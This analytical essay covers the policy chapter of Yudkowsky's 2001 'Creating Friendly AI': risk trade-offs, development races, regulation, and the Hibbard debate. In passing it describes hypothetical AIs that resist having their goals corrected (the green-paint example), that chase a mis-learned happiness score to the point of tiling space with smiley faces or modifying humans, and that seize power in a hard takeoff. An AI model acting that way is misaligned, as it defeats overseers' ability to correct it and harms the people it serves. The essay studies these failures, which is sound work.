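# The policy chapter of Yudkowsky's Creating Friendly AI (2001) on regulation, relinquishment and development races

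## The 2001 document and its way of comparing risks

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* is a document of nearly 280 pages on how to design an artificial intelligence that benefits humans and wants to do so. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it on 15 June 2001, when Yudkowsky was a research fellow there. Most of the document concerns engineering, such as how an AI could recover from its programmers' errors and keep its goals intact while rewriting its own code. The sixth chapter, "Policy Implications" (pages 202 to 214), covers what society should do about AI. Yudkowsky argues that Friendly AI should come before other powerful technologies, that government regulation would do harm, and that nobody could sustain a worldwide renunciation of AI research.

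*Creating Friendly AI* began in September 2000, when Yudkowsky paused work on a longer paper, "Coding a Transhuman AI", to write what he expected to be a small supplement. Eight months later, in the mailing-list post *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), he released a draft more than twice as long as the rest of the parent paper. Policy took up 34 of its roughly 740 kilobytes, less than 5%. The section numbers changed between editions, which can confuse readers of the early criticism. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) cites the passage on regulation as 4.2.1, but it is 6.2.1 in the typeset edition.

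Yudkowsky later wrote that he considered everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That includes both the policy chapter and the design work in *Creating Friendly AI*, though he gave no separate reasons for either. The revisions he described concern design. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates a turning point to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) then replaced the part of the theory that describes what a Friendly AI should aim at.

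The evidence on policy is more indirect. In *Raised in Technophilia*, an essay about his upbringing, Yudkowsky recalls his father saying that if the present system had existed a century earlier, it would have outlawed automobiles to protect the saddle industry. The young Yudkowsky counted people who wanted to regulate nuclear power among the bad guys. This background helps to explain the tone of the 2001 chapter. He has since called for a ban on advanced AI, so his conclusions have changed a great deal, though that doesn't show what he now thinks of each argument.

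### The ideas behind the policy chapter

Yudkowsky uses "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit humans and do not harm them, from the point at which they can make real-world plans to any higher level of intelligence. "Friendly" describes the AI's behaviour, and he does not assume that it would have human feelings of friendship.

An unFriendly AI lacks these goals, most often because its makers got something wrong. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory, gives an example in which nobody means any harm. A car factory's AI has one absolute goal, to paint cars green, and the factory decides to switch to red. If the AI understands its own goals and can modify itself, it will resist the change, because a future self that wanted red cars would paint fewer green ones. The proposed remedy is an AI that treats its goals as probable rather than certain, knows that they came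 from fallible people, and therefore accepts corrections.

The second idea is the "seed AI", Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to improve itself by understanding and rewriting its own code. Each improvement would make it better at designing the next, and he expected this loop to end in a hard takeoff, a jump from human-level ability or less to superintelligence within days or hours. He assumed the fastest case partly out of ordinary engineering caution, just as a bridge designer plans for far more traffic than anyone expects, but he also thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. The first AI to go through one would have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world, and its makers would get no second attempt. For policy, almost everything therefore depends on who finishes first and whether they have taken Friendliness seriously.

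The last idea is the "adversarial attitude", Yudkowsky's name for treating an AI as a hostile, humanlike mind that its makers must restrain. Humans evolved resentment and a desire for power, but in his view neither will appear in software unless somebody puts it there. He thought people who expect a rebellion therefore guard against the wrong failures, adding layers of safeguards that take effect only after the AI's goals have gone wrong. He did accept precautions that a Friendly AI could itself agree to, such as protection against radiation corrupting its memory. The adversarial attitude matters in the policy chapter because he expected lawmakers to share it.

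### The debate of 2000 and 2001

The chapter joined an argument that was then about a year old. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned readers of *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter atom by atom) could make humans an endangered species. Bill Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and his warning was news because it came from inside the industry. Markoff (2000) described him as breaking ranks with his optimistic colleagues to ask scientists to step back from dangerous advances. The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears, but his *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) argued that abandoning whole fields would push the work underground, into the hands of the least responsible people. He did accept "fine-grained" renunciations, such as a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under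 which researchers would not build devices able to copy themselves in the natural environment.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, supplied the vocabulary. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, a paper first drafted in 2001, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential risk is the extreme case on both counts: it threatens either to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war that humanity could recover from does not qualify, however terrible. He then divided existential disasters into four kinds and gave the name "Bangs" to sudden extinctions, whether by accident or on purpose. He listed eleven Bangs in rough order of probability:

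1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear holocaust
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living
4. badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered biological agent
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. something unforeseen
8. physics disasters
9. naturally occurring disease
10. asteroid or comet impact
11. runaway global warming

Yudkowsky cites the fourth place in Bostrom's ranking as a sign of how serious unFriendly AI is. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bostrom offered the order mainly as a starting point for discussion and gave no probability for any single entry. He did say it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%, but he called this a subjective opinion. The two texts are also not independent, since Bostrom refers the reader to Yudkowsky's own April draft for further analysis of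 badly programmed superintelligence.

### Picking the less bad risk

Yudkowsky takes the motto for his method from Machiavelli's *The Prince*. Machiavelli wrote that no state should believe it can always find a safe course, because whoever avoids one trouble runs into another, and that prudence lies in "picking the less bad as good". Yudkowsky applies this to technology. He argues that every available course, including trying to stop, carries some existential risk, so it is sensible to look for the one that carries the least.

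He thought most people would get this comparison wrong. They are not used to thinking about existential risks and would struggle to name two or three of them. When they do meet one, they run from it, possibly into something larger. He illustrates the mistake with a choice between two options:

- a 95% chance of facing a 90% existential risk, together with an alleged 5% chance of escaping existential risk altogether
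- a certainty of facing a 20% existential risk

The first option leads to disaster with probability 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, which is more than four times the second option's 20%. The first can still look better to someone who regards all existential risks as equally unacceptable. Such a person ignores the difference between 90% and 20% and sees only that the first option carries an unacceptable risk 95% of the time, while the second always does. Yudkowsky adds that wishful thinking makes this worse because it can make a hopeless escape plan look like a real chance, which is why his example includes the word "alleged".

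The psychological claim the chapter makes resembles a finding by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people will often gamble to avoid a sure loss. Yudkowsky's references include their 1986 article on the framing of decisions. But the chapter contains no experiment on how anyone weighs extinction, and Bostrom was more careful. He found the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous, and warned that even firm evidence about personal risks would not transfer easily to existential ones. The arithmetic of the example does not depend on the psychology, because however people feel about the two risks, 85.5% is worse than 20%.

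The example names no technology and no policy, and its figures are illustrations, not estimates. Its use in the chapter is plain enough, though, because the 5% hope of complete escape stands where a ban on AI would stand. Put generally, suppose that a ban succeeds with probability p and that success removes the risk entirely. If the ban fails, the world faces a risk F. If developers go ahead now, it faces a risk D. The ban then carries a total risk of (1 − p) × F, and it is the safer choice only when

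(1 − p) × F < D, which is the same as p > 1 − D/F.

With F at 90% and D at 20%, the ban must have a better than 78% chance of success. The 5% in the example falls far short. Only the ratio of D to F matters, so a failed-ban risk of 9% and a development risk of 2% would give the same answer. Other inputs give very different ones:

| Risk of developing now (D) | Risk if the ban fails (F) | Chance of success the ban needs |
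|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | above 78% |
| 45% | 90% | above 50% |
| 80% | 90% | above 11% |
| 20% | 40% | above 50% |
| 20% | 25% | above 20% |

If developing now is at least as dangerous as a failed ban, the threshold drops to zero or below, and any chance of success favours the ban. The case against a ban therefore requires both that p, the ban's chance of success, is low and that F, the risk from a failed ban, is well above D, the risk from developing now. Yudkowsky opens the chapter with a claim close to the first premise. He writes that society never goes back in time or even stands still, and that any proposal has to be a way of moving forward. He makes this claim before comparing any risks, and the 85.5% example provides no evidence for or against it.

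### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most important omission is the value of delay. It divides bans into successes and failures, but a ban that holds for fifteen years and then collapses is something in between. If researchers use those years to learn how to make AI safe, F falls. A drop from 90% to 40% lowers the required chance of success from 78% to 50%, as the table shows. F can also rise, if the ban leaves the field to people who care less about safety. Judging which effect is more likely requires evidence from outside the formula.

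A successful ban may not be safe either. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses would still exist, and the world would have to face them without the help of advanced AI. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent halt to technological civilisation would also count as an existential disaster, even if everyone survived. If S is the risk that remains after a ban succeeds, and S is smaller than F, the condition becomes p > (F − D)/(F − S). With S at 10% and the other figures unchanged, the ban needs a chance of success above 87.5%. If S reaches 20%, the same as the risk of going ahead, even a ban that was sure to succeed would not make the world safer.

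The comparison also counts only the probability of catastrophe. It omits the cures that a ban would delay and the restrictions on liberty that enforcing it might require. It does not allow for mixed policies, such as limiting the most dangerous projects while supporting safer ones.

The numbers are also hard to estimate. Nobody can measure how often a given policy leads to existential disaster, because humanity has never had one, and learning by trial and error is out of the question. People must therefore rely on judgement, which hope can distort on either side. Yudkowsky warns that frightened people will overrate p. People who are building an AI have just as strong a motive to underrate D, and an error in D can change the answer greatly. If D is really 60% and not 20%, the threshold falls from 78% to 33%. His own institute's record is a reason for some modesty about forecasts in this field.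 In *What is Friendly AI?*, it said it believed true AI could be created in ten years, a view it admitted was "confessedly unconservative", but no such AI had been created by the end of 2011.

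## The case for building Friendly AI before other technologies and rival projects

Even if every course of action carries some risk, people can influence which dangers come first. Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI to be built before molecular nanotechnology, soon after computers became powerful enough to run it, and before any project that neglected Friendliness could finish. He argued for each goal separately, and some of those arguments have held up better than others.

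### AI before nanotechnology

Yudkowsky thought AI was the only powerful technology whose makers could give it a conscience. At the extreme, he imagined a "Sysop", a Friendly superintelligence that would oversee the whole material world and make other technological disasters impossible. But he expected benefits even from Friendly AIs of roughly human ability in ordinary jobs. One that worked in nanotechnology could build defences and refuse to develop weapons. Others could earn a reputation for fairness and make political arguments less biased. He also pictured an AI that refused to target cigarette adverts and told people who wanted this done to "go buy a tool-level AI". That example points to a weakness in the idea, since a refusal prevents little harm if people can buy an obedient substitute.

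Yudkowsky argued that AI should be developed before nanotechnology because safe AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. He also believed that AI was the safer technology, but called this "logically beside the point".

Some simple algebra shows why this is enough. Let *a* be the risk of disaster when AI arrives and *n* the risk when nanotechnology arrives. Suppose that a Friendly AI would cut *n* to a smaller figure, *m*, while safe nanotechnology would leave *a* unchanged. The chance of surviving both is then:

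- (1 − a)(1 − m) if AI comes first
- (1 − n)(1 − a) if nanotechnology comes first

The factor (1 − a) appears in both expressions, so developing AI first is better no matter how dangerous AI is. With invented figures of 40% for *a*, 30% for *n* and 5% for *m*, humanity's chance of survival is 57% if AI comes first and 42% if nanotechnology does.

The answer can change if the risk from AI depends on when it arrives. Suppose developing nanotechnology first gives researchers twenty more years to study Friendliness, which lowers *a* to 15%. The chance of survival is then 59.5%, slightly better than 57%. But Yudkowsky had reason to expect *a* to rise instead, because he thought nanotechnology would soon produce enormously powerful computers, on which people could build an AI with much less understanding of what they were doing.

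Bostrom made a broader version of the argument in his paper on existential risks. He recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. He favoured speeding up superintelligence because humanity would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", and having it early would help with many other threats. With nanotechnology, he worried about the interval between the first self-copying weapons and the first adequate defences, which superintelligence would shorten by speeding up the whole field. He allowed an exception for anyone who wants the first superintelligence to be an uploaded human. They have a reason to want nanotechnology sooner, because it would greatly help with uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer.

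### The forecast behind the urgency

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected disaster without AI. In *Major Technologies*, a mailing-list message from January 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's main hope was a "quick kill via AI". Otherwise he expected either "grey goo" (self-copying machines that consume the Earth) or a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology.

By March, Yudkowsky had estimated that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving, as quoted by Den Otter (1999) in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He thought the most realistic dates were before 2015 for nanotechnological war and 2020 for a self-improving AI to reach superhuman ability. At the very best, his own project might succeed by 2006, but the war might start as early as 2003. Den Otter objected that Yudkowsky overrated the threat from weapons in the hands of ordinary people and underrated the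 threat from minds far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky (1999), in a reply under the same heading, answered that a superintelligence might at least turn out to be benevolent, whereas grey goo could not. He concluded that people should create one "as fast as possible", almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. He added the requirement of Friendliness to this case for speed over the following two years.

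*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) gave nanotechnology at least an even chance of arriving by 2010 and expected AI around 2020 if nobody made a special effort. Yudkowsky planned to bring AI forward to 2010, or preferably 2005. He ruled out uploading because he expected it only in 2040, too late to catch up. If nanotechnology arrived first anyway, his fallback measures included survival stations in space and an AI designed in advance to run by brute force on the new computers.

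Nobody has built nanotechnological weapons or fought a war with them. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on his record as a forecaster, counts his prediction about nanotechnology as a clear miss and describes it as a substantial part of the reason for founding the Singularity Institute. The 2001 policy chapter gives no date for nanotechnology, so the miss does not refute its comparison of developing AI first with developing nanotechnology first, but it removes most of the reason to rush. If such weapons are still decades away, AI will probably arrive first anyway, and its developers can spend longer on Friendliness. A defender of the argument could replace nanotechnology with another danger, such as engineered pandemics, but would have to show that it is close and that a Friendly AI would reduce it.

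### Why faster computers favour careless builders

The argument about computing power does not depend on a particular date. In March 2001 a single chip performed about a billion operations per second, and Yudkowsky expected this to keep doubling every couple of years. He pictured a falling line, rather than the usual rising curve of computing power that produces AI when it reaches the power of a human brain. The line represents the intelligence researchers need to build an AI, and it falls because brute computation can partly replace insight. Peaks beneath the line represent the abilities of the best existing projects, and AI arrives when the line touches the tallest peak.

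Faster hardware does not obviously make Friendliness easier in the same way. Yudkowsky saw it as a problem of architecture, content and depth of understanding. When AI first becomes possible, he hoped, anyone brilliant enough to build it would also be brilliant enough to make it Friendly. As the line keeps falling, AI comes within reach of people who could build it but could not make it Friendly. He listed five factors that determine how dangerous this becomes:

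- the intelligence needed to create AI, which falls as computing power grows
- the intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of Friendliness, which computing power does not change
- the intelligence needed to apply such a theory
- the intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary
- how much differences in intelligence affect progress, compared with differences in funding and luck

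Yudkowsky argued that more computing power would mean fewer years before a hard takeoff, a faster takeoff, and possibly a less intelligent AI when the takeoff began. With "supersaturated" computing power, such as a single machine a thousand times as powerful as a human brain or a global network a million times as powerful, somebody might create an AI by accident. He concluded that the best time to build Friendly AI is shortly after AI first becomes computationally feasible, and that waiting would not make Friendliness any easier.

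That conclusion depends on the assumption that time, like faster chips, does not solve the problem. But Yudkowsky expected to improve his theory "with time and experience", and once someone has found a good theory, others only have to understand and apply it. The argument is stronger against pausing research on Friendliness than against pausing the building of AI while that research continues.

Yudkowsky trusted the brightest researchers to lead, but accepting that Friendliness is necessary may depend more on temperament and incentives than on intelligence. A builder who skips checks saves time and could finish ahead of brighter competitors. In an outline for a paper on AI arms races between states, Shulman and Armstrong argue that the powers with the most optimistic or cavalier attitudes to risk would be more likely to take the lead.

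His fifth factor has turned out to matter a great deal. *On Deference* points out that in a 2008 debate Yudkowsky still pictured a small team making a breakthrough in a basement with little computing power, whereas huge amounts of computation and data have been central to recent progress. Differences in funding therefore matter more than he expected. Yudkowsky did consider this possibility in the 2001 chapter, where he wrote that if money matters more than brilliance, safety will depend on how widely the AI community knows and accepts a workable theory of Friendliness.

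### Ten rival projects, but not a hundred

A careful project might still lose to a careless one if Friendliness took a lot of work, but Yudkowsky predicted that it would not. He thought even an all-out project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. By that estimate, a project that ignored Friendliness would save at most about 9% of its labour, which would matter far less than differences in funding and talent.

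Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to a "controlled ascent", in which programmers slow an AI's self-improvement. The slowdown has to be short compared with the project's lead, or a less careful rival will overtake the project.

This argument assumes that there is enough computing power to build an AI, but not so much that brute search becomes as good as design. With supersaturated computing power, developers could use directed evolution, generating huge numbers of programs and keeping the ones that work best. Yudkowsky thought Friendliness would be somewhat harder to achieve this way. More importantly, search would make the rest of the work so quick that Friendliness would take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that "cheated" by skipping it would finish first. He wrote that humanity might then survive if there were ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

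Yudkowsky gives no calculation for these numbers, but a simple one shows why the number of projects matters. If each project has an independent 95% chance of taking Friendliness seriously, the chance that all of them do is about 60% for ten projects and 0.6% for a hundred.

### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a fuller model. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

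Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

The easiest case to follow is the one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each team then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If it lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and each such gain is worth *s* × *e*. Against this, it runs the extra risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases it would have won anyway. Setting *se*/*µ* equal to 1/*n* gives

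s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A larger *µ* raises it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The table shows the probability of disaster under different assumptions about what teams know, using the model's formulas with *µ* = 10 and *e* = 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
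|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 10 | 0% | 9% | 38% |
| 20 | 50% | 52% | 58% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Public knowledge of every team's capability is dangerous here because the leading team sets its safety according to its lead over the second team, and takes few precautions when that lead is narrow. When teams know only their own capability, only the weaker ones take risks. Adding a few teams can then make the race safer because a weak team becomes less likely to win, as the fall from 1.3% to 0.5% shows. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both *µ* and enmity are low.

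The contrast between ten and a hundred teams depends on the choice of *µ*, so it supports Yudkowsky less than it appears to. Ten teams already produce a risk of about 90% with *µ* = 1, while a hundred teams with *µ* = 100 produce a risk between 0% and 37%, depending on what they know. The model supports his general claim that more rivals are dangerous when cutting corners brings a large advantage, but it doesn't support any particular limit on the number of teams.

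Yudkowsky feared that a cheat would overtake the careful projects, but in the model the most capable team always wins whenever teams know at least their own capability. The danger comes from the precautions that team gives up to stay ahead, so having a bright and well-informed leading team does not guarantee safety.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, share technology or agree on common aims. In the table's public-knowledge case, halving enmity cuts the risk from 38% to 22% with ten teams, but only from 90% to 80% with a hundred.

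The model assumes that every team understands how dangerous its own AI is, whereas Yudkowsky worried most about people who would not. A team that wrongly believes its AI is safe will take risks even without competition. The model also omits a more hopeful possibility. In an online discussion of the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, one reader suggested that teams may need some kinds of safety just to make an AI that works in the real world.

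### Which case describes today's AI

Present-day AI does not fit neatly into either of Yudkowsky's cases. Developers write a training program that adjusts billions of numerical settings until the system performs well. Nobody designs the resulting abilities piece by piece, so the method is closer to directed evolution than to the hand-built AI he had in mind. But computing power is far from supersaturated, and it is expensive enough to limit the leading developers to a small group of companies, closer in number to his ten than to his hundred.

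Programmer-hours are a poor measure of the time and resources that safety work takes. A small safety team may need a large share of a company's computers for its experiments, and a few weeks of extra testing can be long enough for a company to lose its lead, even if the testing takes little labour. So even if Yudkowsky's prediction about programmer-hours is right, careless projects could still gain a significant advantage.

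Some leading developers think competition threatens safety. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of Google DeepMind, described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories. If precautions put a company at almost no disadvantage, there would be little reason for such a race. But his remark is an insider's opinion and does not measure how much safety any company has given up.

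At least one developer also appears to have tried to limit the number of its rivals. Willison (2026) reproduced an email, made public in a lawsuit, that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sent to its board in October 2022. Altman proposed releasing a language model that people could run on their own computers, arguing that this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer rivals would usually lower the risk, but a company also has commercial reasons to want fewer rivals, and the quoted passage does not mention safety.

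### Selective support and its side effects

Yudkowsky's preferred policy was "selective support", which meant choosing the technology you want to come first and helping it along. Its great practical advantage is that it works on any scale. A law has no effect until it has enough support to pass, but a single donor or researcher can advance Friendly AI a little straight away, and every additional supporter adds to the effect. The Singularity Institute followed this policy by starting its own Friendly AI project, urging other projects to take up Friendliness, and spreading its theory as widely as it could. Yudkowsky recommended supporting the institute as one of the most effective things an interested reader could do, so his preferred policy would also fund his own work.

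In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, agreed with the institute that heavy regulation was unwise and relinquishment infeasible. But he thought Friendly AI needed public money to gain momentum over less friendly versions. He did not think officials knew enough to write detailed requirements, or even to define success clearly enough to offer a prize. He therefore proposed research grants like those of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked.

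McGinnis's government grants would provide far more money than private donations could in 2010, but they would lose part of what made selective support attractive, because someone would have to persuade a legislature to fund them and a panel would have to judge which ideas about Friendliness are sound. McGinnis also wanted the grants to speed up AI itself, partly because he expected AI to help governments foresee the effects of other new technologies. If the safeguards failed, the grants would have made dangerous AI arrive sooner.

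The same problem affects private support. Anyone who argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to need a conscience also tells investors that it will soon be powerful. By Yudkowsky's standard of relative rates, such advocacy helps only if it advances Friendliness more than it advances AI in general.

There is good reason to think that Yudkowsky's work advanced AI. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky strongly influenced Thiel's early investments in AI, inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped to connect the company with Thiel. In a February 2023 post reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Altman credited him with getting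 many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind to get funding when few took the subject seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman's ranking deserves some caution, because he was writing about a prominent critic of his company and nobody knows how much longer investors would have taken to turn to AI without Yudkowsky. But Altman is not the only source for the introduction to Thiel. Yudkowsky has said that the launch of OpenAI badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. If Altman is right about how the company began, a campaign to put Friendly AI first helped create one of the rivals Yudkowsky most feared.

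## The case against government regulation

Selective support doesn't require legislation, and Yudkowsky advises people who favour it not to ask for a law as well. He puts a minus sign in the heading of his section on regulation and begins the section by saying that he wouldn't want Congress to enact even *Creating Friendly AI* itself.

### Why he expected a law to do harm

Yudkowsky was already relying on the brightest researchers to lead the field and make their AIs Friendly, whereas a committee would enforce whatever guidelines its members found most plausible. He asks why a committee that couldn't solve the problem of AI would solve the problem of Friendliness. A defender of committees could answer that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with mathematical proofs, but this helps a regulator only if reviewers can check Friendliness.

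Yudkowsky allows that a review board could do some good, even if its members understood Friendliness less well than the average researcher. They would only have to understand it better than the weakest of the leading projects. But they might also cause chaos by imposing their ideas on all the others. If ten projects are equally likely to finish first, and nine carry a 10% risk of disaster while the tenth carries 80%, the overall risk is 17%. If a board cuts the worst project's risk to 40% but raises the others' to 12%, the total falls to 14.8%. If it raises the others' to 15%, the total is 17.5% and the board has done harm. Much therefore depends on the board's powers. A board that could halt a project but not redesign it would delay good projects somewhat without spoiling their work.

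Yudkowsky also expected lawmakers to choose the wrong rules. Most discussion at the time was about "Asimov Laws", named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots have built-in commands to obey people and not harm them. Yudkowsky had heard many proposals for compulsory AI features, which were always supposed to be "unbreakable" or "nonremovable". He thought this absolutism gave people a psychological boost and would lead them to treat the best parts of his design as loopholes. An AI that can revise its goals can correct its programmers' mistakes, but people who picture it as a captive planning an escape will want to forbid those revisions. The result would be something like the car-painting AI that refuses to switch from green paint to red.

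Yudkowsky argued that official backing could do damage even if lawmakers picked a good theory, because political influence would replace open argument and slow the theory's improvement. His later rejection of *Creating Friendly AI* supports this argument. By 2006 he was telling a critic that he no longer held its ideas and that it was "a legitimate example of what not to do". A statute based on it would have bound developers to a design that its author had dropped within five years. Legislators can reduce this danger by letting an agency set and revise the technical details, though the agency would still be open to political pressure.

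### What a court could check

Even a correct theory would be hard to enforce. Yudkowsky contrasts enforcing such a theory with enforcing a nanotechnology rule from the Foresight Institute, under which any device that carries the plans for its own manufacture should encrypt them, so that a single copying error scrambles the whole blueprint. A faulty copy then can't build anything, so the machines can't evolve. An inspector can check compliance fairly easily by examining how the device stores its instructions.

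Some parts of a Friendly AI would allow a similar but harder inspection. An inspector might establish, for example, that the AI treats its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence and not as final. But Yudkowsky saw no way to verify "unity of will", meaning that the AI and its makers are not working against each other, or to verify that the programmers had been honest with themselves about their reasons for the goals they taught it.

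Yudkowsky compares a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code made of self-contained parts that can be changed separately. Programmers who understand modularity will try to write such code anyway, and the law can only force the others to write code that looks modular. He concludes that if a court can objectively verify obedience to a law, obeying that law can't guarantee a Friendly AI.

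The second condition is very demanding. Building codes are useful even though they don't guarantee that every building will stay up. By the chapter's own method of choosing the lesser risk, a law is worth having if it lowers total risk at all.

Yudkowsky preferred informal pressure from people who understand the theory and can use their own judgment to assess how well a project is doing. They could use lists of design features and test problems, but not as their only tool. The Foresight Institute's guidelines describe a loose precedent, in which privately funded biologists kept submitting genetic-engineering experiments for review under National Institutes of Health rules, although they didn't have to. Informal pressure is limited, however, because a developer who disagrees can ignore it.

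Yudkowsky's last objection is ethical. He says that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" is a poor basis for a social process, and that it fails completely once a second person says the same. But the objection also applies to a small group that sets out to build the first superintelligence, and one of his early critics made a similar complaint.

### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published his critique on 9 May 2003. He argued that individual researchers might make the breakthroughs, but wealthy organisations would soon obtain them and own the largest machines. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion, not $5,000, and to have close personal relations with huge numbers of people. He argued that corporations would give these AIs the goal of profit, and governments political and military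 goals. In his view, only a strong public movement, acting through elected government, could make the AIs serve everyone.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that there was "nothing to fight over". Anyone skilled enough to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it values that represented all of humanity. Anyone less skilled would lose control of it whatever they had intended, so people fighting over its values were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He feared incompetence far more than greed. He then listed six assumptions that he found in Hibbard's position, and rejected all of them:

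1. AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals.
2. An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory to work from.
3. There is no rapid self-improvement and no decisive "first" AI, because everyone's technology advances at about the same rate.
4. Anyone can give an AI any morality, in a form that is reliable and that people can understand.
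5. Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
6. Officials can identify the design choices that matter to the public, and developers' conflicts of interest matter more than their greater competence.

Hibbard denied holding some of these views. He said he had never claimed that safe AI would be easy or that an AI's goals would be short-term. To the fifth point, he replied that government workers already regulate the design of nuclear plants. In a later message, he added that designers would have to convince the regulators, many of whom would be very smart.

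The second and third assumptions describe the present fairly well. A few companies train similar systems by similar methods, more computing power has brought more ability, and the leading company keeps changing. Hibbard was also right about who would own the machines. Yudkowsky has the better case on the fifth assumption. Nuclear engineers can predict from theory when a reactor will overheat, but nobody can reliably read an AI's goals from the billions of numbers inside it.

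Yudkowsky said he was concerned with AIs capable of a hard takeoff, and that he might write off the problems of other AIs as "ordinary politics". His case against regulation is therefore much weaker for a period, perhaps a long one, in which AI is powerful but does not rapidly improve itself.

### A rule for machines above a certain speed

On 26 May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged advocates of regulation to name one specific rule, in enough detail to be enforceable, that would improve the chances of a good outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said that no advocate had yet been able to do so. This was a fairer test than the one in the chapter because it asked for an improvement rather than a guarantee.

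Hibbard answered three days later with a draft. It covered any artifact that learns and can perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second, where he guessed *N* to be 10<sup>15</sup>. The artifact's only initial reinforcement value, the thing it is rewarded for bringing about, had to be "human happiness". Experts on human behaviour would train a separate program to measure happiness from faces, voices and body language. Harmless applications could get exemptions.

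Hibbard offered two ways to enforce this. Under the strict one, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Under the milder one, private projects could obtain licences, but inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to prove that they complied. Either chips above a certain speed would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate, or manufacturers could sell them only to approved computing centres. Police would cultivate informers, and treaties would set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. He admitted that he had no experience of law enforcement and that professionals would need to refine these proposals.

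The draft combines a rule about what an AI should value with a system for finding and inspecting large projects. Either could exist without the other, and they have fared very differently.

### Why the happiness rule fails

Yudkowsky immediately objected, in the exchange that Hibbard reproduced on 30 May, that a drug producing euphoria would satisfy the happiness rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with the right expressions. The AI would seem to work well until it became powerful enough to replace people. A year later Yudkowsky gave the better-known version of the example, in which an AI trained to make humans smile covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

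Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory, because it assumes an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence doesn't help if the goal is wrong. Training teaches the program to sort the examples it has seen, and these include no molecular smiley faces. If the learned measure gives such objects a high score, a superintelligence may understand that its makers would be horrified and still pursue the score. By the time it can manufacture the faces, it is too late to correct it.

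Hibbard eventually withdrew the proposal for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument and called it moot. His admission is closer to Yudkowsky's remark about the euphoria drug, which Hibbard had dismissed in 2003 by saying that his love of his wife's happiness never gave him the idea of drugging her.

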